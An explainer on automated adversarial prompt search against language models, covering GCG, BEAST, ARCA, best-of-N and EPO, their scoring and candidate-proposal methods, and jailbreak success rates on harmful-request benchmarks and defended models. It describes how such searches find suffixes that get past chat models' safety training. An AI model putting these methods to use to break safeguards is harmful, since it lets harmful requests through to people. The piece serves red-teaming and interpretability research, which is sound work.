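# Using language models to propose candidates in adversarial prompt search

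## How a search for adversarial prompts works

An adversarial prompt search automatically looks for text that makes a language model do something the searcher has specified in advance, such as produce a particular word or strongly activate a particular internal feature. The best-known use is testing whether any string of text, however odd, gets past a chat model's safety training. Interpretability researchers use much the same procedure to find out what a component inside a model responds to. Nearly all such searches work by trial and error: a program makes variations on a prompt, measures each one, keeps the good ones and repeats the process. Methods differ mostly in where the variations come from. One obvious source is a language model, since it already lists the tokens likely to come next.

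### Tokens and surprisal

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 of them for the Llama models). The model uses the tokens so far to compute one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

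Products of small numbers are awkward, so people work with logarithms. The surprisal of a text is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. Surprisal per token is the cross-entropy, and the exponential of the cross-entropy is the perplexity. For example, if a model gives "the" a probability of 0.5 at the start of a text, "old" 0.1 after "the", and "lighthouse" 0.02 after "the old", the three-token text has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001. Its surprisal is 6.91 nats, its cross-entropy 2.30 and its perplexity 10. Replacing "lighthouse" with a token a thousand times less likely doubles the surprisal to 13.8 and raises the cross-entropy to 4.61 and the perplexity to 100, so a single unlikely token can greatly increase the perplexity of a short text.

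Short texts also have high perplexity because the model has little context to predict from. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that 12-token slices of the Pile, a large training corpus, have a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. A perplexity of about 40 is therefore typical for real text of this length, and 121 is only one standard deviation higher. Perplexity is only a loose proxy for fluency. One of the paper's prompts for making the open model Pythia-12B predict the word "dog" is "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your". Its perplexity of 91 is within the ordinary range, but few people would call it natural.

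### Prompts, scores, proposals

Each prompt x has a score s(x), which the search tries to raise. (Many papers instead minimise a loss, which is the score with its sign reversed.) Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, describe modern prompt optimisers as a two-step loop that generates new prompts, then tests them and picks the best for the next round. The generating step draws from a proposal distribution, and the picking step is called selection. Beam search keeps several partial prompts and extends each of them. Coordinate ascent changes one position at a time, Markov chain Monte Carlo accepts or rejects each change using a probabilistic rule, and evolutionary search maintains a population. All of them fit the loop, and Bhargava and colleagues note that the algorithms differ mainly in how they generate candidates.

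Almost any measurable quantity can serve as the score. The simplest is the probability that the model produces a chosen output. Bhargava and colleagues took 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text, each 8 to 32 tokens long. For each fragment, they searched for up to ten tokens to put in front that would make the actual next token the model's most likely prediction. They succeeded more than 97% of the time on all three models. When they instead drew the target uniformly from the model's whole ranking of next tokens, down to the least likely, the success rate on Falcon-7b was 46%.

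The target output can also be a collection of long texts. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 responses to an ordinary prompt, then searched for a different prompt that made those same responses as probable as possible. They scored each candidate by summing the log-probabilities of the responses. Raising this score lowers an estimate of the KL divergence between the two prompts' output distributions. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical.

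Another common score is the activation of an internal feature. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, with only a few active at once. Each direction is called an SAE latent, and the score is how strongly the prompt's last token activates it. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, one latent responds to words like "bit" and "little", and another to text about magnets.

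A searcher may also want text on which two models disagree. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared a full model with a "circuit", the subset of its components that earlier researchers had credited with a narrow task. One task was to finish sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The KL divergence between the full model's prediction and the circuit's averaged 5.15 across a million test cases but reached 14.64 in the worst case, and the worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) applied a similar score to two separate models at each position of the same text. It divided the KL divergence by the sum of the two predictions' entropies so that places where both models are unsure count for less. The differences it found were uninteresting, such as one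 model setting out its options with headings and the other with bold type. Each study amounts to a single round of search, because it collected a pool of texts and ranked them by score without altering them in response.

### Gradient-ranked substitution

A one-round search takes a lot of compute if good prompts are rare. The alternative is to improve a prompt through small changes, the smallest of which is replacing one token. A 20-token prompt with a 32,000-token vocabulary has about 640,000 possible replacements, so scoring them all exactly would take about 640,000 runs of the model for each step.

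*HotFlip* (2017) introduced a way around this for classifiers that read text character by character. It uses the model's gradient to estimate which swaps are promising. AutoPrompt later applied the idea to prompts, and *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) developed it into Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method that most later work builds on or competes with. One round of GCG works as follows.

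1. Write the prompt as a table with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Put a 1 in the column of the token now in that position and 0 everywhere else. This is a one-hot encoding. Multiplying a row by the model's embedding matrix gives the same vector as looking the token up, but a multiplication has a derivative and a lookup does not.
2. Run the model forward to get the loss, then run one backward pass to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry in the table. The estimated effect of replacing token u with token v at some position is the derivative in v's column minus the derivative in u's column.
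3. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative derivatives. The derivative for u is the same whatever replaces it, so it drops out of the ranking.
4. Make B copies of the prompt. In each copy, pick a position at random and put in a random token from that position's shortlist. Run the model forward on all B copies to get their exact losses, and carry the best one into the next round.

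According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), the estimate covers every possible swap with a single backward pass, instead of a separate forward pass for each. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) optimises 20 tokens over 1,000 rounds, with k and B both set to 256. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, each round narrows 640,000 swaps to 5,120 and tests 256 of those, so the whole run makes 256,000 exact evaluations. In the paper's listing of the algorithm, the best prompt in the batch replaces the current one even if it is worse, so the score can fall from one round to the next.

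Step 4 takes most of the computation, as *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) points out, but it is hard to skip. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to an entry in the table, whereas a real swap takes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, and the loss can do almost anything in between. Cardoso and colleagues checked how good the estimate is on SAE latents. Among the sampled swaps that raised the activation, the gradient ranks were spread almost evenly across the shortlist, though the top ranks held a disproportionate share of the total gain. The gradient seems to work as a coarse filter that occasionally turns up an excellent swap.

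GCG needs access to the model's weights and a score that is differentiable with respect to the one-hot table. It can also be used for tasks other than attacks. For example, *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) uses it to find text that matches a given image, and the score is the similarity between the text and image embeddings.

### Why the prompts read as gibberish

GCG's output typically mixes languages, scripts, stray punctuation and pieces of words. For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil", Melamed and colleagues got a string that contains "aerate soil" and "ways" among fragments, with the Hungarian word "két" in place of "two". The string reproduced the original prompt's behaviour far better than GPT-4's readable guess did, with a KL divergence of 3.7 against 19.4.

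The search produces unnatural prompts mainly because it never considers the prompt's likelihood. It shortlists tokens by their effect on the loss and selects candidates by comparing losses, and the loss depends only on the output or the feature. Of the 32,000 tokens that could fill a position, perhaps a few dozen would read naturally there, so a search that ignores fluency will nearly always settle on one of the others. Changing one token at a time then makes fluency hard to recover. Thompson and colleagues point to two-token words, where replacing either token alone leaves nonsense even if replacing both would give a better and more fluent prompt.

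The gradient may also bias the search towards strange tokens. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that GCG prompts rely on tokens that are rarer in the training data than those of the natural prompts they imitate. They conjecture that models have learned too little about rare tokens, which would give the optimiser a stronger signal. Splitting words into pieces does not fully explain the gibberish, because the search also produced it on a small model they trained on children's stories with a vocabulary of whole words. There it turned "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass" into a string of words beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw". They also found that nouns and punctuation have the most influence in these prompts, as they do in ordinary ones.

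A search can be steered toward ordinary text by changing either its objective or the candidates it can propose, and the evil-twins experiments tried a version of each. Across 100 prompts, Melamed and colleagues first added a fluency penalty, a term in the objective that penalizes unlikely text. The resulting prompts had fewer strange tokens but matched the originals less well. The search without the penalty got closer about 70% of the time. Separately, they barred the search from proposing some 15,000 tokens that did not occur in a sample of English. This reduced the number of special characters without a statistically significant change in the match.

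A fluency penalty in the objective leaves every token available as a candidate, but an unlikely token needs a higher score on the rest of the objective to be chosen. The search can instead exclude unlikely tokens from the candidates and rank the rest without a penalty. A fixed list of permitted tokens is a crude way to do this, because whether a token reads naturally depends on its neighbours. Drawing candidates from a language model's predictions takes context into account, but a left-to-right model uses only the tokens before the position being changed. A replacement in the middle of a prompt may therefore fit what precedes it but clash with what follows.

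### Five candidate tokens

An invented example shows how the two approaches behave differently. Suppose five tokens could fill the next position in a prompt, with the probabilities p and scores s below. The last three columns give s + λ log p, the score after a fluency penalty of weight λ.

| Token | Probability p | Surprisal (nats) | Score s | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
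| First | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1 | −0.04 | −0.25 | **−0.59** |
| Second | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.4 | 0.16 | **−0.20** | −0.80 |
| Third | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.3 | −0.08 | −0.65 | −1.60 |
| Fourth | 0.049 | 3.02 | 1.0 | 0.40 | −0.51 | −2.02 |
| Fifth | 0.001 | 6.91 | 3.0 | **1.62** | −0.45 | −3.91 |

A search that tests all five tokens and has no penalty picks the fifth, which has by far the highest score. A search that draws three times from the model has only a 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3%, chance of testing that token. It would need 693 draws to have an even chance. If the search keeps the best-scoring of its three draws, it ends with the second token 58% of the time and the fourth 14% of the time. Its average score is 0.44, compared with 0.27 for a single draw and 3.0 for the fifth token.

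Selection also reduces fluency. A single draw has an average surprisal of 1.15 nats, and the best of three has 1.51, because the tokens with high scores in this example tend to be unlikely. With 10,000 draws, the search would be nearly sure to find the fifth token, and its rule would allow it to keep that token. The fluency that comes from the proposal therefore depends on how many draws the search makes.

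A penalty does not wear off in this way. Given every candidate, it selects the fifth token at λ = 0.2, the second at λ = 0.5 and the first at λ = 1, and further searching changes nothing. However, no value of λ selects the fourth token, even though it is a sensible compromise, with a higher score than the second and a higher probability than the fifth. The choice jumps from the fifth token to the second at about λ = 0.46. A search that draws from the model can therefore find compromises that a penalty of this form never selects.

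Penalties usually use cross-entropy, which is averaged over the prompt's tokens, so in a 12-token prompt the fifth token's 6.91 nats would add only 0.58 to the average. Changing one token also changes how predictable all the later ones are.

The toy example leaves two questions open about real models. How much does drawing candidates from a language model improve their fluency if the search doesn't penalize unlikely text? And how much less effective is the search if the highest-scoring strings are ones the model would almost never generate?

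Researchers have taken four positions on how a search should choose candidate prompts. Some hold that a language model's likely continuations include strong enough candidates, and that a search such as BEAST, which extends prompts with tokens drawn from the model, is faster because it doesn't use gradients. Others prefer to use gradients to select candidates from the whole vocabulary and to penalize unlikely text explicitly, as ARCA and EPO do. Supporters of Metropolis–Hastings and related samplers want each prompt to turn up with a known probability, so that a stated rule governs the tradeoff between fluency and score. Still others argue that a search should combine gradients and model predictions because each misses different tokens.

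## The case for drawing candidates from the language model

Nearly all strings of tokens are nonsense. A 32,000-token vocabulary allows about 10⁵⁴ different 12-token prompts, but only roughly 10¹⁹ of them look ordinary, based on the 3.7 nats per token that Thompson and colleagues measured for real text of that length. There are two reasons to draw candidates from a language model. A search that ignores the model's predictions will almost never find an ordinary prompt, and there are still far more ordinary prompts than any search could test, so it would be surprising if none of them scored well.

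Sampling is also cheap. The search never runs the model backward, as GCG must, which saves time and memory and lets the score be anything the searcher is able to compute. Each forward pass also does two jobs, as Cardoso and colleagues point out: the pass that scores a candidate also produces the probabilities for the token that comes after it. This holds even when the score depends on later text, such as the start of the reply, because a left-to-right model's prediction at the end of the candidate ignores everything that follows. (The saving disappears if the candidates come from a different model than the one under test.)

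A token that replaces one in the middle of a prompt can clash with the words after it. Working from left to right also avoids this, because each new token is added at the end.

### BEAST step by step

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas in BEAST (Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack), which adds a suffix to a user's request one token at a time.

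1. Give the model the request and draw k₁ different tokens from its prediction of what comes next. Each token starts one suffix, and together the suffixes form the beam. BEAST does not score them yet.
2. For each suffix in the beam, draw k₂ different tokens from the model's next prediction and append each one to its own copy. This makes k₁ × k₂ candidates.
3. Add the rest of the chat template to each candidate and compute its loss.
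4. Keep the k₁ candidates with the lowest losses as the new beam, whichever suffixes they came from.
5. Compare the best of them with the best from all earlier rounds, and remember the winner.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the suffixes have L tokens, then return the remembered one.

In the jailbreak experiments, the target t₁ … t_d is the fixed opening of a compliant reply, and the loss is its perplexity, exp(−(1/d) Σ log p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)). Lowering the loss makes the model more likely to begin its reply with those words.

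Suppose the target is the harmless word "Lighthouses", k₁ and k₂ are both 2, and the beam holds "the old" and "a quiet". The draws extend these to four prompts, shown here with the probability each gives the target: "the old harbour" (0.02), "the old keeper" (0.09), "a quiet evening" (0.01) and "a quiet coast" (0.05). The new beam holds the two with the highest probabilities, "the old keeper" and "a quiet coast". If "the old harbour" had reached 0.06, both prompts in the new beam would have started with "the old". The search would then have lost every prompt starting with "a quiet", because BEAST never goes back to change a token.

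Step 5 matters because every round has to add a token, even if all the available ones make the loss worse. It also lets a searcher stop the run at any point and still have the best suffix so far.

Requiring the k₂ tokens to be different makes BEAST test unlikely tokens more often. In the five-token example above, three independent draws include the fourth token 14% of the time and the fifth 0.3% of the time. Drawing without replacement raises these rates to 30% and 0.6%. The effect is strongest when one token has most of the probability. If a token has 99%, as can happen in the middle of a word, at least fourteen of fifteen draws must come from the tokens that share the remaining 1%. BEAST therefore proposes some unlikely text in every round, even before selection.

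Sadasivan and colleagues mostly use k₁ = k₂ = 15 and 40-token suffixes. Each of the 39 scored rounds tests 225 candidates, or 8,775 in total. The GCG run described earlier makes 256,000 exact evaluations over its 1,000 rounds, about 29 times as many, and adds one backward pass per round. With k₁ = k₂ = 3, BEAST scores only 351 candidates. The product k₁ × k₂ sets the time per round, but k₂ alone controls how far down the model's list of predictions the draws reach. The paper sets the two equal for simplicity, but a searcher who cared more about fluency could get the same 225 candidates from 75 suffixes with three draws each.

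### One suffix for several requests

A suffix that continues one request naturally may make no sense after another. To find a suffix that works on several requests, Sadasivan and colleagues take each suffix in the beam, append it to every request, sum each possible next token's logits across the requests, and apply softmax to the sums. They draw k₂ tokens from the resulting distribution, score each candidate by its total loss over all the requests, and keep the best k₁ as before.

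Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities and rescaling the products to sum to 1. Suppose one token has probability 0.4 after the first request and 0.01 after the second, while another has 0.1 after both. The products are 0.004 and 0.01, so the second token is 2.5 times as likely to be drawn. The sum therefore favours tokens that are plausible after every request. It also exaggerates small preferences. If one token has probability 0.5 after each of ten requests and another has 0.3, the first becomes 165 times as likely as the second. With that many requests, the draw probably comes close to taking the k₂ tokens with the highest totals.

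The number of candidates stays the same, but the model has to read each one after every request, so ten requests take 87,750 evaluations instead of 8,775. Sadasivan and colleagues made two suffixes for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, using ten requests for each. The suffixes worked on 95% of those requests and on 84% of 80 others. For the larger Vicuna-13B, the figures were 80% and 68%. Reducing the beam from 15 to 10 lowered Vicuna-13B's rate on the other requests from 68% to 48%, so the wider beam seems to be worth the extra computation here.

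### The one-minute results

The main experiment used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and gave each search one minute on a single graphics card. The baselines were PAIR, in which one chat model repeatedly rewrites a request and another judges the results, and two unrelated methods both called AutoDAN. One is an evolutionary search that starts from handwritten prompts, and the other uses gradients and penalises perplexity. The table gives attack success rates.

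| Model | No suffix | BEAST | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7% | 89% | 46% (PAIR) |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 82% | 44% (PAIR) |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 83% | 68% (gradient AutoDAN) |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0% | 9% | 2% (PAIR) |

Three other models complied with at least 93% of the requests without any suffix, so their results say little about the search. On Vicuna-7B, BEAST reached a 66% success rate in ten seconds with k₁ = k₂ = 3 and 98% in 2.65 minutes with k₁ = k₂ = 15. The larger setting scores 25 times as many candidates and succeeds about 1.5 times as often. Because the larger setting needs 2.65 minutes to finish, the 89% in the table comes from searches that ran out of time well before the fortieth token.

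The obvious problem for this approach is LLaMA-2-7B, where a second minute of search raised BEAST's success rate only from 9% to 12%. Sadasivan and colleagues list this as a limitation. The result doesn't show whether few ordinary continuations work on that model or BEAST failed to find them. Suffixes did affect the model in a separate experiment, which used questions that people often get wrong and searched for suffixes that made a model's own answer as unpredictable as possible. Human raters found 53% of LLaMA-2-7B's answers incorrect with these suffixes, up from 41% without them. Vicuna-7B went from 37% to 52%, but the raters also judged 22% of its answers irrelevant to the question, compared with 2% for LLaMA-2-7B, so some of Vicuna-7B's suffixes may have changed the subject.

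The jailbreak numbers depend on a generous definition of success. Sadasivan and colleagues sampled five replies to each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if at least one reply contained no phrase from a fixed list of refusals. A prompt that gets past the model 30% of the time passes this test 83% of the time, and a prompt can also pass by producing a rambling, useless reply. Human raters, however, confirmed the result on Vicuna-7B, judging 96% of 50 prompts successful, close to the 98% from the phrase list. The paper reports no such check for jailbreaks of the other models.

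A one-minute limit also favors a fast method like BEAST. With no time limit, the evolutionary AutoDAN reached 100% on Vicuna-7B in 2.87 minutes, slightly ahead of BEAST's 98%. BEAST compares much better with the gradient AutoDAN, which took 66 minutes to reach 70%, but the timing comparison leaves out GCG. PAIR succeeded 56% of the time with no time limit, the same as after two minutes, but the experimenters had restricted it to three streams of five iterations.

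Cost and access also complicate the comparison. PAIR and the evolutionary AutoDAN both called GPT-4, then a paid service, and 50 requests with AutoDAN cost $10.25. BEAST needs no outside model, but it needs the target model's next-token probabilities, whereas PAIR needs only replies from the target. Sadasivan and colleagues themselves say that a fair comparison is not quite feasible. Their strongest evidence supports a narrower claim, that a search through the Vicuna models' own continuations found working suffixes against them in a minute or two on one GPU.

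### Drawing whole prompts

Best-of-N sampling is simpler than BEAST, which selects after every token. It draws N complete prompts from the model, scores them all and returns the best. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used ways to choose among a model's answers. *LIAR* (2024) applies it to prompts by trying many natural suffixes after the same request, aiming to keep the text fluent.

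*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) tested a quite different attack, also called "Best-of-N", that scrambles words, changes capitals and corrupts characters at random. Its success rate is not evidence of how well prompts drawn from a language model work.

Best-of-N sampling has no beam to maintain, and its draws are independent, so a searcher can run them all in parallel. Selection also has a limited effect on the text, since it makes no prompt more than N times as likely as it is in a single draw. However, the best score improves slowly as N grows. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) studies a related question, how the riskiest of n user queries changes as n grows, by looking at the threshold that only the top 1/n of queries exceed. For 10,000 queries, this is the 99.99th percentile. By the same reasoning,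 best-of-N finds a prompt from roughly the top 1/N of what the model would write anyway. An even chance of finding a one-in-a-million prompt takes about 693,000 draws.

Selecting partial prompts as they are written can take far fewer draws than selecting among finished ones. Suppose a good prompt requires six particular choices, and the model makes each of them one time in ten. Drawing whole prompts takes a million attempts on average to get all six. A search that can recognise each right choice as it appears needs about ten draws per choice, or sixty in total. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, report a smaller saving for answers rather than prompts. By dropping weak candidates before they are complete, they get high-scoring answers 16 to 32 times more efficiently than with best-of-N.

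The saving depends on whether the score of a partial prompt predicts the score of the finished one. If the score improves only once all six choices are in place, BEAST has no basis for its early selections and loses its advantage. Searches for text that activates an SAE latent may have a similar problem. When the score is the latent's activation on the last token, each round keeps the suffixes whose last token activates the latent most, but the next round appends a new token and scores that one instead. The earlier selection helps only if the activation on the new token depends on the tokens before it.

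### BEAST on newer models

Beyer and colleagues ran BEAST with its original settings on two ordinary chat models and two with extra defences. One of the defended models uses a technique called circuit breakers. The other is a version of Llama 2 that its developers trained to recover and refuse even after it has begun to comply. A separate language model judged whether each reply was harmful, which is a stricter test than looking for refusal phrases. (It was still far from perfect. When two people checked a sample of the single replies it had marked as harmful, they agreed with 59% of its verdicts.)

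Beyer and colleagues also sent the requests many times without any suffix. The table compares the share of 100 requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

| Model | BEAST, 1 reply | BEAST, 50 replies | Plain, 1 reply | Plain, 10 replies | Plain, 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 9% | 27% | 7% | 19% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 52% | 12% | 31% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
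| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover | 0% | 4% | 0% | 2% | 4% |

BEAST clearly helped only on Llama 3.1 8B. On the other three models, fifty replies to a BEAST prompt did about as well as one would expect from fifty replies to the plain request. Beyer and colleagues also tracked refusals over the course of each run and found that BEAST's search reduced them only on Llama 3.1 8B. But GCG's prompts kept improving, so the models still had weaknesses that a search could find.

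Even the success on Llama 3.1 8B appears to take a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one round of BEAST takes as much computation as sampling 45 replies of 256 tokens, so a 40-round run takes as much as about 1,800 replies. Asking the plain questions 1,000 times each produced a harmful reply to 61% of them, compared with 52% for BEAST's fifty replies. Someone who needs only one harmful reply from this model would do better to repeat the plain question. This does not apply to a search for text that activates a feature, because repeating a prompt gives the same activation every time.

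Researchers still use BEAST. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) adapts it to attack several models at once, with a beam of ten and 60,000 search queries. But BEAST ranks near the bottom in two recent comparisons that each give every method the same compute limit, *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) and *Claudini* (2026).

BEAST cannot improve a suffix once it has added the last token, and the beam-search methods in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison stopped after using less than a tenth of the computation available to them. Increasing k₁ would use more of it, but the extra places in the beam may go to suffixes similar to those already there. Increasing k₂ admits less likely tokens, which sacrifices some of the fluency that motivated the method. The remaining option is to run the search repeatedly and keep the best result, as the *Claudini* experiments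 did. This is best-of-N sampling in which each sample is the result of a beam search.

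## The case for ranking candidates by gradient and penalising unlikely text

BEAST can test only the tokens that the model samples, so it would probably miss the best token in the five-token example. A gradient gives at least a rough estimate of how every token would affect the score, including very unlikely tokens. Some researchers conclude that the score should decide which candidates to test, and that a searcher who wants fluent text should add an explicit penalty for unlikely text, weighted to suit the task.

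### ARCA's objective

Jones, Dragan and colleagues set out an early version of this approach in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023). They wanted to find surprising behaviour before a model's release, such as French prompts that the model continues in English. The search has to find both the prompt x and the output o. A function φ(x, o) measures how well a pair shows the behaviour. In the French example, it adds up how French the prompt's tokens are and how English the output's tokens are. The output must also be the one the model gives under greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step.

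Greedy decoding has no useful gradient, because a small change to the prompt usually leaves the most likely token as it was and occasionally switches it altogether. Jones and colleagues therefore replace the requirement with a reward for likely outputs, and maximise

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x).

This λ weights a reward for the output's probability, whereas the λ in a fluency penalty weights the prompt's surprisal. If p(o | x) is above 0.5, greedy decoding is certain to produce o. A product of probabilities cannot exceed any of its factors, so each token of o must have a conditional probability above 0.5, which makes it the most likely token at its position. In practice, greedy decoding often produces o at much lower values of p(o | x).

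The algorithm, Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent (ARCA), starts with random tokens and goes through the prompt and the output one position at a time, looking for the best replacement at each. It stops when the model's greedy output matches o and φ passes a threshold, or after 50 iterations.

### The exact part and the estimated part

Suppose ARCA is updating token i of an n-token output, and v is a candidate. The chain rule of probability splits the output's log-probability into three terms:

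log p(o₁ … oᵢ₋₁ | x) + log p(v | x, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁) + log p(oᵢ₊₁ … oₙ | x, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁, v).

The first term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The second is the model's ordinary next-token prediction, and one forward pass gives its exact value for the whole vocabulary. The third depends on v as an input, so computing it exactly would take a separate forward pass for every candidate. ARCA instead uses gradients to estimate it together with φ.

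AutoPrompt relies only on the gradient, so in this setting it loses the term for how likely the token itself is. The gradient with respect to a token's embedding measures only how the token affects the text that follows. Nothing follows the last output token, so the gradient of log p is zero there and every candidate gets the same score.

To see why both terms matter, suppose ARCA is choosing the first token of a two-token output whose second token is currently "bridge".

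| Candidate | Its probability | Probability of "bridge" after it | Sum of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.3 | 0.001 | −8.11 |
| "stone" | 0.02 | 0.1 | **−6.21** |
| "suspension" | 0.001 | 0.8 | −7.13 |

Ranking candidates by the model's prediction alone would put "the" first. Ranking them by the third term without the second would put "suspension" first, even if the third term were estimated perfectly. Only the sum puts "stone" first, which is the candidate that makes the whole output most likely.

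ARCA also changes how the search makes the estimate. Write g(v) for the part that needs estimating and e_v for the embedding of v. HotFlip and GCG in effect rank candidates by e_v · ∇g(u), where u is the token now in the position. ARCA instead draws k tokens u₁ … u_k at random from the vocabulary, puts each of them in the position, and averages the results:

estimate(v) = (1/k) Σⱼ e_v · ∇g(uⱼ).

The program can process all k versions as one batch, so computing the average still takes a single backward pass. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging reduces noise and gives more reliable information about the whole vocabulary, because a gradient becomes less reliable farther from the point where the search computes it.

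ARCA then adds the exact and estimated parts, shortlists the 32 tokens with the highest totals, computes the full objective for each of those, and keeps the best. (It also uses 32 random tokens for the gradients. Both numbers were simply what fitted reliably in memory.)

The "randomized" in ARCA's name means that it takes gradients at randomly chosen tokens. ARCA chooses candidates by ranking the whole vocabulary rather than sampling from the language model. The model's log-probabilities are one part of the ranking, so a very unlikely token can still reach the shortlist if its estimated effect is large enough.

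The exact term applies only to output tokens. A prompt token's own probability does not appear in log p(o | x), so ARCA ranks candidates for the prompt by the averaged gradients alone. The model's predictions help ARCA choose outputs, but by themselves they do nothing to make its prompts read naturally.

### Which part helped

Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on GPT-2 with 762 million parameters and on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Both models are now small and old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they separate the two ideas. The baselines were AutoPrompt and GBDA. GBDA keeps a probability for every token at every position, adjusts all of these probabilities by gradient, and then picks the most probable token at each position.

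In one experiment, Jones and colleagues fixed the output, a toxic comment of one to three tokens, and searched for a prompt of two to eight tokens that would produce it. With three-token outputs, every method failed more often than it succeeded, though some of the comments may have no working prompt. The researchers therefore also calculated a normalised success rate, which counts only outputs for which at least one run of some method found a prompt. On GPT-2 with three-token outputs, ARCA's normalised rate was 58%, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. The exact term cannot explain ARCA's lead, because the output was fixed. The researchers attribute the lead to the averaged gradients.

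ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt was smaller on a more benign task, finding prompts that GPT-2 completes with the name of one of the 100 US senators. ARCA succeeded 72% of the time and AutoPrompt 58%. When the search could use only lower-case tokens, the rates fell to 55% and 30%. The better estimate seems to matter more when good candidates are scarce.

The exact term mattered when the search had to choose the output as well as the prompt. ARCA reliably found non-toxic prompts with toxic outputs, while AutoPrompt never found any. AutoPrompt also found no French or German prompts with English outputs, a task on which ARCA had some success. These failures show that a gradient alone is bad at choosing output tokens, but they provide little evidence about how well it chooses prompt tokens, which is all that most adversarial searches have to do.

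For the surprise-toxicity task, Jones and colleagues scored toxicity one token at a time. They left a neural toxicity classifier out of the objective because the search returned text that fooled the classifier without being toxic. Stronger search makes this kind of problem worse because it is better at finding whatever text raises the score.

A later comparison suggests that the choice between ARCA and GCG can matter less than how carefully someone runs the search. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports results from a 2023 competition. The organisers had fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to produce certain strings in response to secret triggers, and contestants looked for prompts that would produce those strings. On a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the target string, ARCA scored 0.358, a standard version of GCG scored 0.068,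 and the winning team's GCG scored 0.987. Part of the gap between the GCG runs may be peculiar to these models, because one team found that it could search for a string's trigger much faster by starting from a known trigger for another string.

### Setting the price of fluency

Many of ARCA's prompts were gibberish. To get more natural ones, Jones and colleagues added the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens to φ, with a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1. In some runs they also fixed the opening words, such as "She said". The penalty came from GBDA, whose original objective penalised surprisal under a language model and, separately, departures from the source text's meaning. Jones and colleagues present selected prompts from across these settings, so the examples do not isolate the penalty's effect.

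The choice of target model also affected fluency. Without a penalty on unlikely text, prompts that ARCA found on GPT-J had a log-perplexity, measured with GPT-3, 0.6 to 5 points lower than those it found on GPT-2. The upper end of that range is large, given that the search and objective were the same.

The penalty's weight, λ, sets how much the score must rise to justify less likely text. With λ = 2, a change that adds one nat of cross-entropy must raise the score by at least two units. The right weight therefore depends on the scale of the score, which varies a lot in interpretability work. One neuron may peak at an activation of 3 and another at 10, so a weight that produces readable prompts for one feature can produce gibberish for another.

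Cardoso and colleagues offer two refinements. One is a threshold c, below which a prompt pays nothing. A prompt with cross-entropy H pays λ × max(0, H − c), so the search has no reason to give up score for text that is already predictable enough. The other is a schedule that raises the weight during the run:

λₜ = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(t − t_mid))).

The weight reaches half its maximum at round t_mid, and s controls how sharply it rises. The search can explore strange text with little penalty at first and has to move towards ordinary text later. But the searcher still has to choose λ_max, and now c, s and t_mid too.

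### EPO step by step

Thompson and colleagues avoid committing to one price by searching at several prices together. Their Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) maximises

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ × cross-entropy(t),

where f is the feature's activation, or any other differentiable score, on the prompt t. In Thompson and colleagues' experiments, the search runs as follows.

1. Start with eight random 12-token prompts and eight weights, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. Each weight has one slot in the population.
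2. For each prompt, shortlist 512 tokens at each position as GCG does, but use the gradient of the whole objective, including the penalty.
3. Make 32 children of each prompt by random single-token substitutions from the shortlists.
4. Evaluate all 256 children. Give each slot the child that has the highest L_λ under that slot's weight. One child may win several slots, and may win a different slot from its parent's.
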